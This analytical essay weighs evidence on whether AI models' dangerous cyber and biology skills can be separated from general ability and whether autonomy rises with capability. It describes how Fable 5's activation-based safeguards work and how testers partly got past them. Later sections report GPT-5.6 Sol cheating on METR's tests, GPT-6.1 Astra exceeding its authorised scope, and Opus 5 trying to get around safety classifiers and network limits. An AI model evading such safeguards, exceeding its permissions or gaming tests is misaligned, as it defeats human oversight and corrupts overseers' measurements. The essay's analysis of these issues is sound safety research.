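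Three runs are very few, but they point to another explanation. Opus 5 may be worse than Mythos 5 at long projects that require judgement, which would make it worse at building exploits even if neither model had any special cyber training. Finding a crash is a short task with a clear result, much like the biology tests on which the two models were level. Against this explanation, Opus 5 did well on the Institute's networks, which also require long sequences of actions, and long office work was one of the areas where it improved most over Opus 4.8.

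Anthropic also tested Mythos 5 with people. In one test, six pairs had 16 hours to plan a defence of rice crops against an imaginary engineered fungus, with the model's help. Three pairs included a plant-disease specialist and three included a general microbiologist. Two of the three pairs with a general microbiologist beat all the specialist pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility. Expert graders estimated that such plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 still couldn't replace the few world-leading experts a team would need to develop a new biological weapon, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It ran no such trials with Opus 5 because it considered Mythos 5 the stronger model, so its view that Opus 5 is less dangerous in biology depends a good deal on the protein-design runs.

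These scores provide little evidence about whether dangerous biology can be separated from the rest. Virology scores rose from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 along with nearly everything else, as we would expect if the domain claim were true. But Anthropic mentions filtering these models' training data only in general terms, and doesn't say that it removed any biology.

### Why the gap is hard to explain

The most important missing fact is whether Anthropic trained Mythos 5 on cybersecurity. In describing the training, Anthropic mentions public and private data, synthetic data from other models, and later fine-tuning toward the character it wants Claude to have, but it doesn't mention cybersecurity.

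Opus 5 and Mythos 5 are almost equal on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, with scores of 162.1 and 161.3 and wide margins of error. If Mythos 5 did receive specialised training in exploitation, the difference between the two models' exploitation skills would roughly measure what that training adds at a given level of general ability. That would count against a strict form of the domain claim, since Opus 5 would have kept its general ability without acquiring all of the dangerous skill.

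If Mythos 5 had no cyber training either, the gap would have to come from something else, such as size. Anthropic doesn't disclose its models' sizes, but thezvi notes in *Claude Opus 5* that Opus 5 is faster than Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, and costs half as much, as you might expect of a smaller model. Thezvi attributes Opus 5's weakness at hacking and dangerous biology partly to Anthropic avoiding relevant training. That is a reasonable guess for hacking, but Opus 5 is also weak at dangerous biology, where Anthropic doesn't claim to have avoided any training.

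A model can also learn about security from its general training data, even if its developer doesn't deliberately train it on cyber tasks. Opus 5 learned from public web pages up to May 2026, which include a great deal of writing about security and may include discussion of some of the browser flaws in these tests. Coding practice presumably taught it more, because a model rewarded for fixing bugs learns to find them, whether or not its developer considers this cybersecurity training.

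Nearly all the scores come from Anthropic, which sells the models and would like customers to think of Opus 5 as both highly capable and fairly safe. Scores that show Opus 5 matching Mythos 5 on everything except cyberattacks support that image. This is no reason to think the figures are false, and Anthropic did publish the Institute's less convenient findings in full. But OSS-Fuzz is an internal test, and Anthropic chose which nine CyScenarioBench challenges to report.

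Anthropic didn't train Opus 5 for cyber skill, but it also didn't try to remove that skill, which is what the domain claim is about. The model's 99 exploits show that a developer who trains a strong programmer and takes no special steps will also get a fairly capable hacker. They don't show what would happen if the developer filtered out writing about security, or trained the model with a detachable group of neurons for cybersecurity, as Anthropic did in small models with GRAM. Opus 4.7 is the only model here whose developer tried to reduce its cyber skill, and Anthropic has published too little for anyone to judge the method. A proper test would be to train two large models identically except for the cyber material, then compare their ordinary coding and their ability to exploit flaws they had never seen.

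The gap has persisted in a newer generation. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all of its cyber tests, including ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz and the Firefox test. Since Mythos 5.1 is a newer model, we can't tell how much of the difference comes from cyber training and how much from general progress.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

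Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights and differ only in access restrictions. Fable 5 is about as good as Mythos 5 at most things but performs like Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. This makes it look like a much cleaner success than Opus 5, although no capability was removed from the model.

The restriction on Fable 5 has two stages. A simple detector monitors the model's internal activations during every conversation. When it detects suspicious activity, it passes the conversation to a separate language model trained to recognise attacks, which helps decide whether to block it. In Anthropic's apps, a blocked request goes to Opus 4.8. On ExploitBench, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. A customer therefore gets Opus 4.8's ability to write exploits, although Fable 5's weights still contain the ability that produced 132 exploits.

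Anthropic put similar safeguards on Opus 5, so it evidently didn't trust the lack of cyber training to make the model safe. The one exception is that Opus 5 will look for flaws in source code, which programmers write, while its safeguards block the same search in compiled programs, which users receive. Attackers often have only the compiled program, whereas defenders usually have the source. Both searches use much of the same skill, so it would be very hard to remove one from the weights and keep the other. A classifier can separate them because it only has to recognise whether the user has supplied source code or a compiled program. Anthropic also offers exemptions to security professionals.

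The safeguards have held up fairly well. By 5 June, a public contest to break a very similar system on Opus 4.8 had drawn about 100,000 attempts. Two of them got past the safeguards on a single task, and none produced a method that worked across tasks. The UK AI Security Institute made faster progress against Fable 5 itself. Within a few hours, its testers had a method that got answers to individual questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, the method sometimes worked for several steps of an attack, but not reliably for a whole one.

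Fable 5 has a similar restriction on biology. Anthropic concedes that, in this area, a sophisticated and well-resourced state could, with a determined attempt, have a significant chance of using Mythos 5's abilities without the safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights.

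## Whether autonomy has grown together with capability in released systems

If the autonomy claim is true, models with more knowledge and better reasoning should also be better at working for long stretches without direction. Since 2023, released models have improved greatly in both capability and autonomy. That fits the claim, but the same pattern would appear if developers had trained their models to work alone because customers pay for it.

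### What a time horizon measures

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is the best-known record of how demanding a task a model can finish unaided. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, pays programmers and other specialists to do a set of tasks and averages their successful times. A model then tries each task six times through a harness, the software that gives it tools and lets it act step by step. METR fits a curve to the results, in outline:

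P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ *H* − log₂ *t*)))

where *t* is the time the task takes a human expert and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. *H* is the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task it should complete half the time. With invented values of 200 minutes for *H* and 0.6 for β, the model would succeed at 77% of 50-minute tasks and 23% of 800-minute tasks.

The horizon measures task difficulty, and METR warns against reading it as the time a model can work alone. In the podcast transcript *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez recalls Anthropic's claim in late 2025 that Claude could work for more than 30 hours without help, building an app like Slack. METR (2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from about the same time, at 320 minutes. Both figures can be right, because the 30 hours is the running time of one project that Anthropic chose to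 mention.

The tasks do require persistence. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a long task, because a thousand people could split them up. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system in which each fix exposes a new problem. Getting past such obstacles is what Soares meant by "wanting". But METR supplies the task in every run, so a time horizon measures what a model can do, not whether it is inclined to act without instructions.

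### The two series side by side

The table pairs time horizons with scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines many benchmarks. The horizons of GPT-4 and GPT-5 come from METR, and the rounded figure for o1 comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Epoch Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 125.8 |
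| o1 | December 2024 | about 40 minutes | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 150 |

From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the horizon doubled almost six times and the index rose 24 points, about four points per doubling. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites a similar rule of thumb of about five points per doubling of the 80% horizon (the length of task a model completes four times out of five).

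Both series have kept rising. METR put Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, and Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra 167 points on its index in September. According to Zvi's *AI #195*, its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was level with Anthropic's newest model, Claude Fable 5.2, on the index in November.

Estimates of recent models' time horizons are very uncertain. When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, which Lee attributes to the model's success on some of the hardest tasks in the set. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Before METR changed its set of tasks, its estimate of GPT-5's horizon was 137 minutes.

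*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Getting from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The early part of the rise, from GPT-4's horizon to about half an hour, probably makes the growth in ability look larger than it was.

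Even with perfect measurements, a rise in both capability and autonomy would be weak evidence that one produces the other, just as correlated test scores are. Epoch's capability index also includes some agentic tests, so the two measures overlap. The Claude models' uneven profile in Epoch's data is more informative, because it suggests that a developer can raise agentic skill faster than mathematical skill.

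### Clean tasks and real work

Nearly all of METR's older tasks have clear instructions and a result that a program can check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published in November 2026, includes some that don't. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Some other capabilities were still improving exponentially.

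Figures from inside AI companies show a similar lag. Naam calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolating from the index and METR's tests gives horizons 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. Part of the gap comes from how task length is defined, since METR times skilled outsiders, who can take up to ten times as long as someone who knows the field well. Even a tenfold correction leaves a factor of three or four. Naam is arguing against the forecasters, but he raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, which narrows the gap.

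This is some evidence that high scores don't bring autonomy. A defender of the autonomy claim can answer that a model which loses its way after 16 minutes of real research is not very capable at research yet. That answer is fair, so these figures can't settle the matter. To count against the claim, a model would have to understand the work as well as a good researcher and still be unable to continue without one.

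### Whether developers trained for it

Long autonomous work has improved most where developers can reward it. Reinforcement learning produced much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics, according to Newsroom America, because a program can check the answers. It is harder to use where success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. This roughly fits Ngo's view that a system acquires each part of agency only if its training rewards it.

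The original time-horizon paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), attributes the growth mainly to greater reliability and better recovery from mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. Better reasoning could come from general training, but a developer would train a model specifically to recover from mistakes and use tools, so the growth probably comes from both kinds of training.

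*METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the same data, reports that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of developers' computing budgets. If horizons slowed while general scores kept rising at the same rate, that would suggest that much of the earlier growth came from training aimed at long tasks.

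Developers disclose little about how they train models to work on long tasks. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) states fairly directly that OpenAI trains its models to keep their private reasoning as a task goes on, and to continue from a summary when the conversation gets too long. Anthropic's description of how it trained Opus 5 doesn't mention practice on long tasks, though the model improved a great deal at them. METR spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data, some of it about how the company trains its models. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), to avoid helping competitors.

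Commercial demand makes the record harder to interpret. If Gwern is right that agents outcompete tools, every developer has a reason to train for autonomy, and the two series would rise together even if the two abilities were unrelated. The record lacks a comparison between two large models with the same pretraining, only one of which was then trained on long tasks. If the model without that training matched the other on hard short questions but could not sustain a long project, the autonomy claim would be false, at least at that level of capability. GPT-4 was a bit like this, since it could write competently about almost any subject but had a horizon of 3.5 minutes. However, nobody would now call it highly capable.

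### The same model in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the test's makers ran one model in two harnesses in September 2026. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

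| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the same weights, Astra's best scores were 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with reasoning off in the second harness than with maximum reasoning in the first. The 99.9% run was also cheaper, at $18,817 compared with $26,098.

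OpenAI had already found the likely reason in tests of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to figure out the game again each time. As the record grew, the model could also no longer see its oldest moves. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the record raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

A system's ability to keep working on a task can depend heavily on its memory, which an operator can change without modifying the weights. An operator who wants a model that knows a lot but can't run long projects could therefore wipe its reasoning after every step. Like other access restrictions, this wouldn't stop someone who stole the weights, because they could write a harness that keeps the reasoning.

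The last 37 points of Astra's score depend on the model as well as the software. Sol scored 7.8% in the Standard harness, so switching to Astra in the same harness added 55 points. OpenAI also trains its models to use retained reasoning, so the Standard harness removes something the model was trained to use. A model without that training might gain much less from the same memory. ARC Prize also cautions that its games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most tasks people would want an agent to do.

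The games are less relevant to the claim about goals, even though goal-setting is one of the four skills that ARC-AGI-3 tests. Astra worked out aims without being told them, but the designers had set the aim of every game.

### How hard models try

Tom Everitt and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tried to measure goal-directedness separately from ability in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. They defined it as the extent to which a model uses the abilities it has toward the goal it has been given. Their tasks required gathering information, mental effort and carrying out a plan, and they used smaller subtasks to estimate what each model was able to do. In outline:

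goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score its abilities allow − random score)

As an invented example, suppose that acting at random scores 20 on a task, and that a model's results on the subtasks imply it could score 80. If it scores 65 on the whole task, its goal-directedness is (65 − 20)/(80 − 20), or 0.75. A weak model that does everything it can gets 1, which is more than a highly capable model gets if it stops checking its work too early.

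Everitt and colleagues tested models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. A model's goal-directedness was fairly consistent across tasks and differed from its performance, and most models did not use their full abilities. Prompts that urged them to try harder had only a moderate effect. This is decent evidence that being able to do something and being inclined to pursue it are separate properties, which is a problem for the autonomy claim. But the models date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since had strong reasons to train for persistence. The experimenters also set every goal, so the results don't show whether a model has goals of its own.

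METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating, meaning exploiting faults in the test or using forbidden methods, than in any other public model it had run in the same harness. The model cheated so often that its time horizon depends heavily on how METR counts those attempts. METR thinks the wording of its prompts can also affect the rate of cheating. A model that cheats is very persistent in pursuing a high score, but the score is still part of the task it was given.

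### Agents that exceeded their permitted scope

During 2026 several developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, disclosed that their agents had exceeded their permissions. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

When Anthropic monitored the use of Opus 5 inside the company, it found occasional attempts by the model to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to use a service illegitimately. These made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, about the same as for Mythos 5. Anthropic judged that the attempts were aimed at finishing the user's task, not at any independent goal. It found no malicious actions and no attempts to evade oversight.

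A company may run millions of completions, so a rate below one in 10,000 can still mean many attempts. Ten million completions could include up to 1,000. Anthropic also made the judgement about the model's aims itself, and monitoring detects only what it can recognise. Independent testers have mostly measured other things. METR (2026) published an evaluation of Opus 5.5 in September that used five tasks to assess how much the model could speed up AI research, and did not try to assess its alignment.

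If Anthropic is right about the aims, these incidents support Omohundro's prediction more than they support the goals claim. He predicted that a system with a goal would treat barriers as another problem to solve, and a user's request can supply the goal. The incidents also bear on the autonomy claim, because an agent that goes beyond its instructions to finish a job is somewhat inclined to act without direction. This inclination isn't constant, though. When Astra played ARC-AGI-3 in a third harness that let it write and run its own programs, ARC Prize saw no evidence that it tried to break out of the confined environment.

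Commercial demand affects this evidence too. Customers want an agent that pursues their goals, so developers train models to take up whatever task they receive and try to remove any other aim they notice. If Opus 5 has no goals of its own, that may be because highly capable systems don't need any, or because Anthropic trained them away. Either explanation would make the strict goals claim false, but under the second, a less careful or skilled developer could end up with a model that has its own goals.
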